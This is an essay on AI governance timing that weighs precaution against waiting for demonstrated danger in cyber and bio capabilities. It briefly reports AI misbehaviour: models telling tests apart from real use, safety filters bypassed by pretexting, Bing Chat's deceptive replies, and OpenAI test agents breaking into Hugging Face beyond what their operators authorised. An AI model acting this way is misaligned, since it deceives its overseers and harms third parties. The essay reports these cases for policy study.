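# When to Start Governing Dual-Use AI Capabilities

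## Dual use and the problem of when to act

A dual-use technology can be used for peaceful purposes or to cause serious harm. The term is used mostly in export control. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, gives the standard example of an advanced semiconductor that can go into a games console or a missile's guidance system. In AI, a dual-use capability is an ability of a model that some people can use for benefit or defence and others can use to cause serious harm. Examples include finding flaws in software and helping a biologist work out why an experiment failed.

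Governments already oversee many dual-use goods, and much of the argument over AI is about when to do the same. Legislators who act before anyone knows what a model can do may write rules that miss the real dangers or block useful work. If they wait until after an attack, their rules will come too late for the victims, and perhaps too late to have any effect if copies of the model are by then on thousands of private computers.

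### Why the same ability serves both sides

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an intruder make a program do something its makers did not intend. To find one, a person or a model reads the code, guesses which input might break it, and tries that input. Attackers and defenders both search this way. Their work differs only after they find a flaw, when an attacker writes an exploit and a defender writes a patch.

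The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes a competition that DARPA, the US defence research agency, held to encourage defensive tools. In the final phase, one AI system working by itself found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software, along with others that nobody had planted. Capabilities have advanced since then, and by April 2026 Winter and Bullock could cite the "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" (flaws still unknown to the software's maker) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reportedly found. They add that a company that released an equally capable model to the public without warning would probably have broken no law.

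Attackers and defenders do not gain equally from an AI security tool. An attacker can simply try it, but a hospital or a power company needs some assurance that the tool is reliable before using it on its systems. The industry has no standard way of giving that assurance.

In biology, the dual-use problem arises in laboratory troubleshooting. Virology experiments often fail for reasons that no textbook lists, and people learn to fix them through years of laboratory work. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The same help could serve a vaccine laboratory or someone trying to grow a pathogen for use as a weapon, because the failed step and its remedy can be identical. Only the user's intent differs, and it is seldom clear from the question. Researchers have bypassed the safety filters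 on some models just by claiming that they needed the information for legitimate research.

The 77% and the 94% both come from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do alone, including on dangerous tasks. They don't measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model's help than without it. A high score doesn't guarantee uplift, because a would-be weapon maker still has to buy equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand, and good answers from a model may not be enough to get them through those steps. According to Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, the earlier uplift studies in biology found little or no effect. A later study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. The earlier studies had small samples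 and used models that soon went out of date.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so different models qualify as the field advances. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download. Once they have been downloaded, the developer cannot withdraw the model or enforce its safeguards. On the benchmarks available in late 2025, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

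### The control dilemma, the pacing problem and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge gave the classic account of the timing problem, known as the control dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, a government could change its course cheaply but cannot reliably predict which effects will matter. By the time the effects are clear, firms have invested in the technology and users depend on it, so changing course is slow and expensive.

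According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, Collingridge saw more promise in keeping decisions about a technology flexible or reversible, so that mistakes are easier to undo, than in trying harder to forecast. This advice suits a model that runs on its developer's own servers, since the developer can correct it, limit who uses it or switch it off. It suits an open-weight model badly because the developer loses most of its control on the day the weights are released, whereas control of cars or power stations became more expensive over decades.

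Regulators would face the control dilemma even if technology moved slowly, but technology also changes faster than the law can, which legal scholars of emerging technologies call the pacing problem. Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. A law that does pass can soon be out of date. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act, which the US Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping and which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. They think the pacing problem applies to agencies as much as to statutes, because recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing also take years.

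The evidence dilemma is the same predicament at the level of a single policy decision. Bengio and colleagues define it as the difficulty policymakers face in deciding about a new technology while the science on its benefits and risks is still weak. If policymakers act on thin evidence, their measures may be ineffective, unnecessary or even harmful, and may become entrenched. If they wait for strong evidence, serious harm may come first. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described a more severe form of the second danger, in which a sudden leap in capability makes mitigation impossible. It also listed two approaches that might ease the dilemma: measures that take effect when new evidence of risk appears, and rules that require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model.

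Waiting alone will not produce the evidence. Developers keep much of what they know about their models private. A researcher who tested directly whether a model helps people make a biological weapon might break national security law or an international treaty, so uplift studies use harmless stand-ins such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Under these conditions, ten years of waiting could bring little progress on whether models help people make such weapons.

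Different risks can call for different answers to this dilemma. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan for making very capable AI systems safe, accepts that early mitigations based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive. It still rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harms are severe, but it defers certain risks until more is known about the capabilities behind them. This deferral relies on the expectation that people will foresee those risks early enough to develop mitigations, as long as safety research speeds up in parallel. Whether that expectation is safe to rely on depends on how much warning people get and how long the mitigations take to develop.

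### The dates on which the dispute turns

Five dates matter: when someone credibly forecasts a capability, when a model first has it, when it is widely available, when serious harm occurs, and when a safeguard starts working. A safeguard's lead time is the interval between the decision to adopt it and the date it starts working. If the lead time is L and the safeguard must work by date D, the last day to decide is D − L.

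Suppose the credible forecast comes in month 0, a frontier model first has the capability in month 12, an open-weight model makes it available to anyone in month 22, and the first serious harm follows in month 30. Compare a safeguard that takes six months with one that takes two years.

| Event | Month | Last month to start a 6-month safeguard | Last month to start a 24-month safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
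| Credible forecast | 0 | – | – |
| A model first has the capability | 12 | 6 | −12 |
| The capability is widely available | 22 | 16 | −2 |
| Serious harm occurs | 30 | 24 | 6 |

Suppose a government decides to act in month 12, on the day an evaluation finds the capability. The first harm is still a year and a half away, so critics will call the decision premature. A quick safeguard, perhaps a filter on the model combined with a check on who may use it, would work by month 18, four months before the capability spreads. A slow one, such as a statute or a programme to replace old software in hospitals, would not work until month 36, half a year after the harm. To have the slow safeguard ready before the harm, the government would have had to start by month 6, when it had only a forecast and no model yet had the capability. To have it ready before the capability spreads, the government would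 have had to start two months before the forecast was made.

The same decision is therefore early relative to the harm but too late for some safeguards to be effective. Whether a decision is early or late depends on the reference date and the safeguard's lead time. Two people who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about the timing if one counts from the first capable model and the other from the first victim.

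Dates are also harder to establish in real cases than in invented ones. A model may have a capability for some time before anyone knows, even inside the company that developed it. Bengio and colleagues report cases in which outside testers added software around a model and reached greater cyber capabilities than pre-release tests had found. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust. Wide availability might come through theft instead of an open release. No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but a stolen frontier model would reach its new owners with no lag. Even the date of harm can be uncertain, because a rise in recorded cyberattacks may come from AI assistance or from better detection.

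In 2025 several developers acted at another point, when they could no longer rule out a capability. Anthropic's tests did not establish that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for dangerous weapons-related knowledge, but the company could not rule out that further testing would show it had, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent, saying it lacked definitive evidence. It is hard to say whether these companies acted before or after the danger was demonstrated, and the answer depends mostly on what counts as a demonstration.

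### What "starting" can mean

People who argue for or against starting governance now may have different acts in mind. The mildest is gathering information, by requiring developers to report test results or incidents to an agency, protecting employees who disclose dangers, or running evaluations. Winter and Bullock, who advocate reporting rules, describe one that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden and later abandoned. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies asked for changes to what they would have to report and how often, but none objected to the basic idea.

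Governments can build capacity by hiring people who understand the models, setting up secure places to test them, and giving an agency legal powers that it can adapt as the technology changes. Outside government, defenders build capacity by rewriting vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. This work mostly requires money and staff. Restricting development or release, whether through a licence requirement, a limit on who may use a model or an outright ban, can keep a useful tool from everyone, including defenders. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions on cyber capabilities could slow the spread of defensive technology and weaken national security.

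Much of the apparent disagreement about timing arises because people have different measures in mind. An official who says it is too early to regulate frontier models may be thinking of licences, while a researcher who says the work should have begun years ago may be thinking of incident reports. Those two views are compatible. Winter and Bullock hold both, urging governments to avoid overregulation for now and to spend almost without limit on preparation.

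The separation is imperfect. A reporting duty can grow until it hampers the work it was meant to monitor. An agency with new powers may also look for occasions to use them. Winter and Bullock call this objection legitimate and answer it with oversight by elected branches of government. Some rules also fit two categories, because a legislature can adopt a rule today that restricts nothing until a model shows a particular ability.

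Clarifying the meanings also does not settle the hardest case, in which somebody proposes to hold back a model that has so far hurt nobody. There are four main positions on what to do about such models and what to do beforehand. The first is to act before proof, imposing restrictions while the danger is still a forecast if the possible harm is grave enough. The second is to wait for proof, relying on existing law until a danger has appeared and basing new restrictions on that evidence. The third is to prepare now and act on agreed triggers. Its supporters want information and capacity at once, but want restrictions to take effect only when a model crosses a threshold, set beforehand, for computation, capability or expected harm. The fourth is to use the time before a capability spreads. Its supporters expect the capability to spread and want defenders to prepare during the interval, which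 the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

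## The case for acting before the danger is demonstrated

A government that restricts a model before it has hurt anyone gives up real benefits to avoid an uncertain harm. People who think governments should sometimes do this rely on four premises:

1. Some harms are irreversible.
2. Safeguards against those harms take a long time to build.
3. AI capabilities grow faster than institutions learn about them.
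4. The companies best placed to produce evidence of danger have reasons not to produce it.

If all four are true, a government that insists on proof has in effect decided not to act, because the proof will arrive too late or not at all.

The argument depends most on its premise about how long safeguards take. Few people deny that some harms are irreversible, but someone can accept this and still favour waiting. If every safeguard took one day to put in place, a government could wait until an evaluation found the dangerous capability and still act before anyone misused it. Fast progress and secrecy matter mainly because they leave less time to put slower safeguards in place.

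Some safeguards are slow to build. Anthropic (2026), in proposals for governments, lists surveillance systems, stockpiles, hardened infrastructure and response capacity as investments that take years and that nobody can improvise in a crisis. But these measures strengthen defences and don't keep any model off the market. Filters and access limits, which do restrict models, are much quicker to impose. Long lead times therefore support early spending better than they support early restriction. The important exception is legislation, because a government that could block a release in a day may first need a statute that takes years to pass.

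### Why a high bar for evidence misses some risks

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the fullest defence of the premise about evidence. They were responding to calls for "evidence-based" AI policy, including Governor Gavin Newsom's reasons for his 2024 veto of SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from AI. They accept evidence as a basis for policy but argue that the existing evidence about AI is a biased sample, so a legislature that acts only on what researchers have already shown will keep neglecting the same kinds of risk.

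One bias comes from what companies disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web assistant whose replies were occasionally deceptive or threatening. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on how they arose. Companies also have a legal reason to stay silent. Casper and colleagues quote advice to businesses warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault may be creating evidence for the other side in a future lawsuit. They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) as a case in which a company's internal communications about a risk counted against it. This legal incentive is the best support for the fourth premise because it does not require bad faith. A company that follows ordinary legal advice will leave some dangers unrecorded, and perhaps uninvestigated.

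Another bias favours whatever is easy to measure. Researchers can easily check whether a model insults a group of people, and developers can train it not to, but subtler prejudices in the model's associations survive the training and are harder to detect. A systematic study that Casper and colleagues cite also found that many benchmarks for harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capabilities.

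Another difficulty, which matters more for dual-use capabilities, is that a short safe record is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before its last launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues count those successes among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings. But even if each flight had carried a 28% chance of disaster, nine safe flights in a row would still have happened about one time in twenty (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). A few years in which nobody has used a model to make a weapon are similarly weak evidence that nobody will.

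Casper and colleagues also point to the people who do the research. A review of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found far more appeals to technical performance than to users' rights or ethical principles. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. These facts may explain why researchers overlook caste discrimination in India, one of the paper's examples, but they help less to explain any neglect of biological weapons or cyberattacks, which several AI companies study and publicise.

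### The precedents of tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues argue that industries facing regulation have often demanded more evidence to delay it. They draw on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's history of the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each dispute, industry interests promoted biased science that cast doubt on the risk, and they told the public it was too early to act.

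To show how familiar the language is, the paper quotes three statements with their topics removed and asks readers to guess who made them. A cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Fred Singer, arguing against climate policy in 1990, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third comes from a 2024 letter about SB 1047 from members of Congress to Newsom. The paper closes with S. J. Green, who, as head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run the company's campaign of denial and later broke with it. He came to see a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

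The similar wording proves less than it seems to, since an honest scientist who thought the evidence weak would say much the same. The tobacco case is also a poor match for AI in one respect. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and the industry was disputing evidence that existed. There was no comparable body of evidence in 2024 on weapons built with AI's help. The precedent justifies some suspicion of people who ask for proof and would profit from delay. Casper and colleagues apply the precedent to *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article with seventeen authors, five of whom had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. They also warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as part of one camp.

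Ozone depletion is a closer precedent. Scientists predicted the damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it.

### Deciding on incomplete information

A second argument for acting early comes from the study of complex systems, whose overall behaviour is hard to work out from their many interacting parts. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that AI models and the networks around them are such systems. New abilities can appear abruptly as developers scale models up, and experts misjudge when this will happen. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark to resist AI for "several years at least". Earlier models had solved 2% of them, but OpenAI's o3 then solved over 25%. Faults can also cascade, as when a power cut brings down internet connections,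 which causes further power cuts.

In such a system, the harm from delay tends to compound, while the burden of acting early tends to grow only steadily. Suppose that some damage starts at $1 million and doubles every month, and that the restriction that would have prevented it costs users $1 million a month. After ten months, the restriction has cost $10 million and the unchecked damage has passed $1 billion. A regulator who spent those months refining the estimate of the damage would have done better to act on a rough one. Kolt and colleagues use the term "satisficing" for deciding early on incomplete information. For instance, a regulator might tighten a safety standard when testers' interim results show signs of a dangerous capability, without waiting for the final results. They compare this to closing a border in a pandemic, which does the most good while little is known about the disease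 and may do none by the time the disease is well understood.

The case for acting early depends on the damage doubling. If the damage grew by a fixed amount each month, delay would do only ordinary harm. The harm from a restriction can also compound, for example when it holds back a tool that other defensive tools would have built on. Kolt and colleagues accept that the case for precaution depends on whether a risk is likely to spread swiftly and exponentially, and they leave the testing of particular settings to future work. A contagious engineered pathogen would meet this condition, and malware that copies itself between connected systems might, but a break-in at a single company would not.

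### Strong precaution and precaution that counts costs

Arguments of this kind draw on a legal doctrine, the precautionary principle, whose versions lead to very different policies. The strong version prohibits an activity until somebody proves it safe. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, comes close to this. Under the charter, an activity that threatens nature "shall not proceed" if people do not fully understand its potential harm. The Wingspread statement of 1998, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. According to *The Precautionary and Risk Based Principles*, a Penn State course page, the strong version does not take costs into account.

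The Rio Declaration of 1992 bars governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for inaction but doesn't tell governments which measures to take, and the term "cost-effective" requires them to consider what those measures cost.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle threatens to be "paralyzing", because it forbids regulation and inaction alike. This is a serious problem for the strong version when it is applied to dual-use capabilities. The strong version forbids releasing a model that finds software flaws, because the model might help an attacker. But if the developer withholds the model, a hospital may go on running software with a flaw that the model would have found. Nobody can prove that withholding the model is safe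 either, so the strong version forbids that too, and the choice can only be made with a version that compares the two dangers.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of human extinction. They regard precaution as a general principle of law that has spread from the environment to public health and biotechnology. This is contested, and they themselves cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel, which noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, a duty to prevent extinction would not obviously require states to regulate a model that hacks banks.

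Google DeepMind applies precaution only to some harms. For most risks, its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends a strategy it calls "observe and mitigate". A developer releases a technology in stages, watches for trouble through monitoring and incident reports, and tightens the safeguards against whatever has gone wrong. To warn against premature rules, the company cites airline deregulation in the United States, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

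Waiting for a danger to be demonstrated fails when one incident could significantly harm humanity, because the first demonstration would be the catastrophe. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule it out by calculation. Google DeepMind holds that the risk of human extinction calls for precaution and the risk of a self-driving car crash does not, and it leaves society to decide the cases in between. Those cases include many of the harms that dual-use models could cause, such as an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals for a week, so the argument does not settle whether these harms call for precaution.

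The company defers even some severe risks, including goal drift (in which a model's aims change as it reasons or learns during use), AI systems that edit their own weights, and the novel dangers of superintelligence. It reasons that people can design better safeguards once they know how a capability will arise, and that capabilities will not leap ahead while computing power and research effort grow gradually. This assumes that each advance will be small, but many small advances could still come within a few months if AI speeds up AI research.

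Google DeepMind's decision to defer goal drift shows how quickly such a judgement can become outdated. The company thought the risk was distant partly because models were poor at learning new skills while in use, and it cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. The best models have since nearly mastered the version it cited. High scores on these puzzles do not show that a model's goals drift, but the company had said it was important to monitor the ability to learn during use.

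The deferred risks do not include misuse by people. For misuse, the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and, if it finds any, introduces safeguards that it prepared in advance based on forecasts. It therefore acts before anyone has been harmed but after a test has shown the capability, which is considerably less cautious than acting on a forecast alone.

### Anthropic's eighteen months

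Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published on 31 October 2024, urged governments to act within eighteen months because the window for preventing risks was "closing fast". That period ended around 30 April 2026.

Anthropic's evidence was mostly the speed of progress. On the hardest section of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the best score had risen from 38.8% in November 2023 to 77.3% in September 2024, close to the 81.2% of human experts. The UK AI Safety Institute had found that several models answered science questions about as well as people with doctorates. Anthropic admitted that the uplift from a frontier model, compared with existing software and internet tools, was still relatively small, though growing rapidly. Its proposals were also modest. It wanted companies to publish their safety policies and the results of their risk tests, governments to have some means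 of checking them, and regulation to give companies a reason to write good policies.

The forecast about capabilities held up well for cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which reportedly found thousands of unknown flaws, appeared just before the deadline. In June 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the cybersecurity risks were "clearly here" and that biological ones might soon follow. California, New York and Illinois had passed transparency laws with Anthropic's support, but Amodei worried that policymakers' early steps were "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

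The claim that a window was closing has held up less well. Anthropic now asks governments for more than it did in 2024, including independent evaluation and some way to block or deter the release of unsafe models, and it evidently thinks these measures would still work. The deadline makes more sense as an estimate of when delay would start to do serious harm. Anthropic is also judging its own forecast. It built the model that bears the forecast out, and it has a commercial interest in people believing that the model is powerful.

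### What to regulate when nobody understands the risk

The main objection to acting before the danger is proven is that the case for precaution doesn't specify what a government should do. A rule written today is a guess if nobody knows which capability will prove dangerous or how it will lead to harm.

Amodei, who believes the dangers are real, supplies the best evidence for this objection. He reports that Anthropic has run into the problem several times with its own safety policy. When a company fixes a rigid list of requirements for future models, he writes, it will very likely devote 95% of its compliance effort to requirements of little importance and find that the list omits some of the largest risks. The 95% seems to be an illustration, not a measurement. Still, a company can rewrite its own policy far more easily than a legislature can amend a statute, and Amodei says the danger of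 misdirected legislation is why Anthropic at first sought only transparency laws.

Casper and colleagues reply that the first rules can be ones that produce evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs the procedures developers follow. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation but is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner.

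They propose fifteen goals of this kind. A government would set up an institute to study AI risks. Developers would register their frontier models, document each model's intended uses and scale, assess its risks, and have an independent party assess them too. They would also report their plans for reducing those risks, monitor their models after release, and document their security, computing resources and shutdown procedures. Regulators would receive all of this and the public a redacted version, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. The remaining goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reporting of incidents.

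Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against the list in February 2025. Counting their entries gives these totals:

| Jurisdiction | In place | Partly in place | Only proposed, in whole or part | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
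| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States each had an institute but no other measure in force. No jurisdiction had given its courts the power to compare developers' documents, a goal that is more important than its single row in the table suggests. Casper and colleagues expect developers to behave differently when outsiders can examine their documents, because a company that must record a danger can no longer protect itself by not writing it down. The American entry is now out of date, since the three state laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents.

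The reply meets the objection for these first rules. A legislature can require developers to register their largest models without a theory of how AI will cause harm. If it sets the computing-power or cost threshold badly, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork. Critics also fear that such rules will lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want.

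But a register does not restrict anyone. The argument for acting before proof began with irreversible harms and safeguards that take time to put in place. A government that only collected reports would learn of a danger sooner but still have no safeguards ready. Reports also contain only what developers know, and an attack of a kind that has never happened leaves no incident to report. A risk assessment cannot be wholly neutral about risks either, because somebody has to choose what to test for. Casper and colleagues do not claim that their fifteen goals justify restrictions, and they accept that ignorance may be a good reason to postpone restrictions.

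Early restriction is easiest to defend when the act it restricts is irreversible. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights and cannot rule out that the model would help someone cause a pandemic. The government can delay the release without knowing exactly how the model might be misused. If three months of tests find nothing, defenders and researchers have lost three months of use. But nobody can recall the copies if the model is released without tests that would have revealed a danger.

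## The case for waiting until the danger is demonstrated

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since worked in the White House and at OpenAI, opposed SB 1047 because he thought it premature. In *The Timing of AI Regulation* (2024), he argued that legislators should wait until the potential for catastrophe was "more clearly demonstrated". He wanted evidence of what models can do and did not require that anyone had been harmed, so a convincing test result would presumably have been enough. He added that he would not necessarily be shocked if the evidence came soon.

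Ball expected waiting to produce a better law, because legislators who know which danger is real can write rules against it. He thought SB 1047's supporters were "stabbing in the dark". Evidence would also push the federal government to act, and he considered Washington better suited than California to regulating frontier AI. He also worried that a state that regulated AI on speculation might go on to do the same to other promising technologies.

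### Ball's three conditions

Supporters of SB 1047 replied that proof would come too late. Ball answered that this could be true only if three things all happened:

1. Models leap from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, meaning something like $500 million of damage.
2. Nobody adequately controls the dangerous models.
3. Policymakers stay indifferent while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

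He found the leap easiest to believe for cyberattacks. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target's size and value than on the attacker's skill, so a model that could search widely for valuable but poorly defended targets might do great harm as soon as it worked at all. He thought people overrated the biological danger, given the practical work a weapon still requires, but he accepted that a model might give a motivated group meaningful help.

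Control could fail in four ways, and Ball doubted each of them:

- **A frontier model is open-weight from the start.** Training one cost billions of dollars, and he thought it very unlikely that anyone with that much money would release a model capable of catastrophe.
- **A closed developer controls its model poorly.** Ball expected developers to watch for misuse. A user who wants help with a weapon must first get round the model's safeguards, and those attempts leave a pattern that the developer can detect.
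- **Open-weight developers catch up and publish a dangerous model.** Meta and Mistral, the companies he had in mind, answered to investors and had the world watching them.
- **A malicious group or state builds its own.** Terrorists would struggle to pay for it, and China's government would have as much to fear from such a model as anyone. A hostile state would also ignore a Californian lawsuit, so SB 1047 could not have helped.

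Ball was most confident that governments would not stay indifferent. During the pandemic, the federal government took control of much of daily life within weeks. It could seize a laboratory's computers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Ball wrote that governments are slow to deal with problems like the federal debt but tend to "lash out aggressively" when they feel threatened.

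### Whether all three must hold

If waiting is dangerous only when a leap in capability, poor control and government indifference occur together, the danger is less likely than any one of them. For example, if the chance of a leap is 50%, of poor control 30% and of indifference 20%, and the three are independent, the chance of all three is 3%. But they are probably not independent. A developer surprised by a leap will also have unready controls, and officials will have less time to act if a model has already escaped control. If the chance of poor control after a leap is 60%, and the chance that government fails after both is 50%, the chance of all three rises to 15%. Even a 3% chance could justify considerable precaution if the harm were a pandemic.

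A bigger problem with the argument is that weaker versions of the conditions can also make waiting dangerous. Two hundred break-ins costing $5 million each would do $1 billion of damage without any single catastrophe, and a modest improvement in models might be enough to cause them. Waiting can also be dangerous when officials are attentive. Suppose a test reveals a dangerous capability and legislators start drafting a law that day. An open-weight model has the same capability ten months later, but the law takes effect after eighteen months. The public is exposed for eight months even though the government acted within Ball's window.

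Some loss of control comes closer to being necessary, because a model that its developer fully controls cannot help a terrorist. But Ball's reasons for expecting control were mostly about customers and rival companies. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's own test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and monitoring customers would not have prevented that. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, acknowledged that the agents acted in ways their operators neither anticipated nor authorised. Ball also wrongly expected the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop publishing its best model by the end of March 2026. In the podcast interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* (The Cognitive Revolution, 2026), he said he still expects this eventually, but that the Chinese state has so far seemed more worried about jobs than about catastrophe.

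Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, explain how a moderate leap in capability could end badly if the government improvises its response. They regard Anthropic's Mythos as a fairly easy case, because companies such as Mozilla could use a private version to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. A few weeks may have been enough for that, but vaccines and stockpiles take much longer to prepare. A government that copes with a cyber model might therefore fail with a biological one even if it responded just as fast.

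They also point out that evidence has to reach the government before anyone can act on it. If no law requires a company to report a dangerous capability, its executives may hesitate to report one after watching officials shut down a competitor's model. This is a more serious difficulty for Ball than slow legislation, because a policy of restricting dangerous capabilities once they become known gives developers a reason to hide them.

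Waiting is dangerous, then, when a safeguard's lead time is longer than the interval between the demonstration and the harm. The size of the leap and the quality of control affect the interval, and the government affects the lead time. Ball's conditions are more useful as three predictions, each of which may prove partly right:

| Ball's condition for danger | What someone who would wait must predict | What would count against the prediction |
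|---|---|---|
| A leap to catastrophe | Weaker forms of a dangerous capability appear early enough to act on | The capability arrives with less warning than the safeguards need |
| Uncontrolled models | Developers keep control until other defences are ready | Release, theft or runaway agents come first |
| Indifferent governments | Governments respond competently within 6 to 18 months | They do nothing, finish too late or adopt rules that miss the danger |

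Since Ball half concedes the leap, his own case needs the predictions about control and government more than the one about warning.

### Permissionless innovation and resilience

Adam Thierer's 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* gave the general attitude behind this case its best-known name. He argued that governments should allow experiments with new technology by default and deal with problems as they appear, unless there is a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. This reverses the Wingspread statement's burden of proof. Thierer's main example is the internet, which the Clinton administration decided in 1997 to leave largely to private companies. No official could have listed in advance the businesses that a licensing system would have prevented, and he thinks policies based on worst-case scenarios tend to prevent the best outcomes.

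Thierer makes an exception for harms that are probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. An engineered pandemic would be irreversible and catastrophic, but before the danger has been demonstrated, people dispute whether it is probable or immediate. The internet is also an easy case for waiting, because a company can usually correct a bad website after launch.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", offer a different reason for restraint. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments can reduce misuse by investing in resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Governments could help schools and power grid operators test their networks, and laboratories that make DNA to order could screen requests more carefully. These measures work whether or not the attacker used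 AI, and they don't require anyone to decide which models are too dangerous to sell.

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with extraordinary intervention, which they define by three features. It restricts an activity because of anticipated harm, it burdens people not directly responsible for that harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government, perhaps through an emergency declaration. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. Precaution can still be warranted, but a government should first ask whether something less restrictive would work. Ball would accept binding rules once the danger was clear, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan would still want to know why better defences were not enough.

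Advocates of waiting also doubt that restriction could achieve much. Controls on nuclear weapons can target enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce for longer would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps even paid access to closed ones, and it might have to do the same for the next technology. They ask supporters of restriction to say where the restrictions would end.

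Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence from cybersecurity is mixed. Programs called fuzzers, which bombard software with unusual inputs until it fails, have for years found flaws on a scale that no person could match. Anyone could download them, and they became standard tools for defenders, who know their own systems better than an intruder does. But fuzzers only find flaws, and defenders who adapted to them may have more trouble with a tool that also carries out attacks. According to the UK AI Security Institute, whose tests Ball cites in a later article, Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, a job that would take a person about 20 hours. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that 15-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they admit that government action might plausibly have reduced the damage.

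Resilience also depends on the government. Legislators must pay for it, agencies must cooperate, and thousands of local organisations must do the work. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government is not known for this kind of effort. If it fails, the country will have neither restrictions nor defences, and they expect that politicians would then resort to extraordinary measures. Their argument therefore gives little reason to delay spending on defence.

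### Rules that are hard to undo

By September 2025 Ball had another reason for restraint. He told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules shape the industry that later rules have to govern. Legislators might focus on AI systems escaping human control when the greater danger was a few companies with too much power. They might regulate models by the computation used to train them when they should regulate companies, or set up an agency that those companies would come to dominate.

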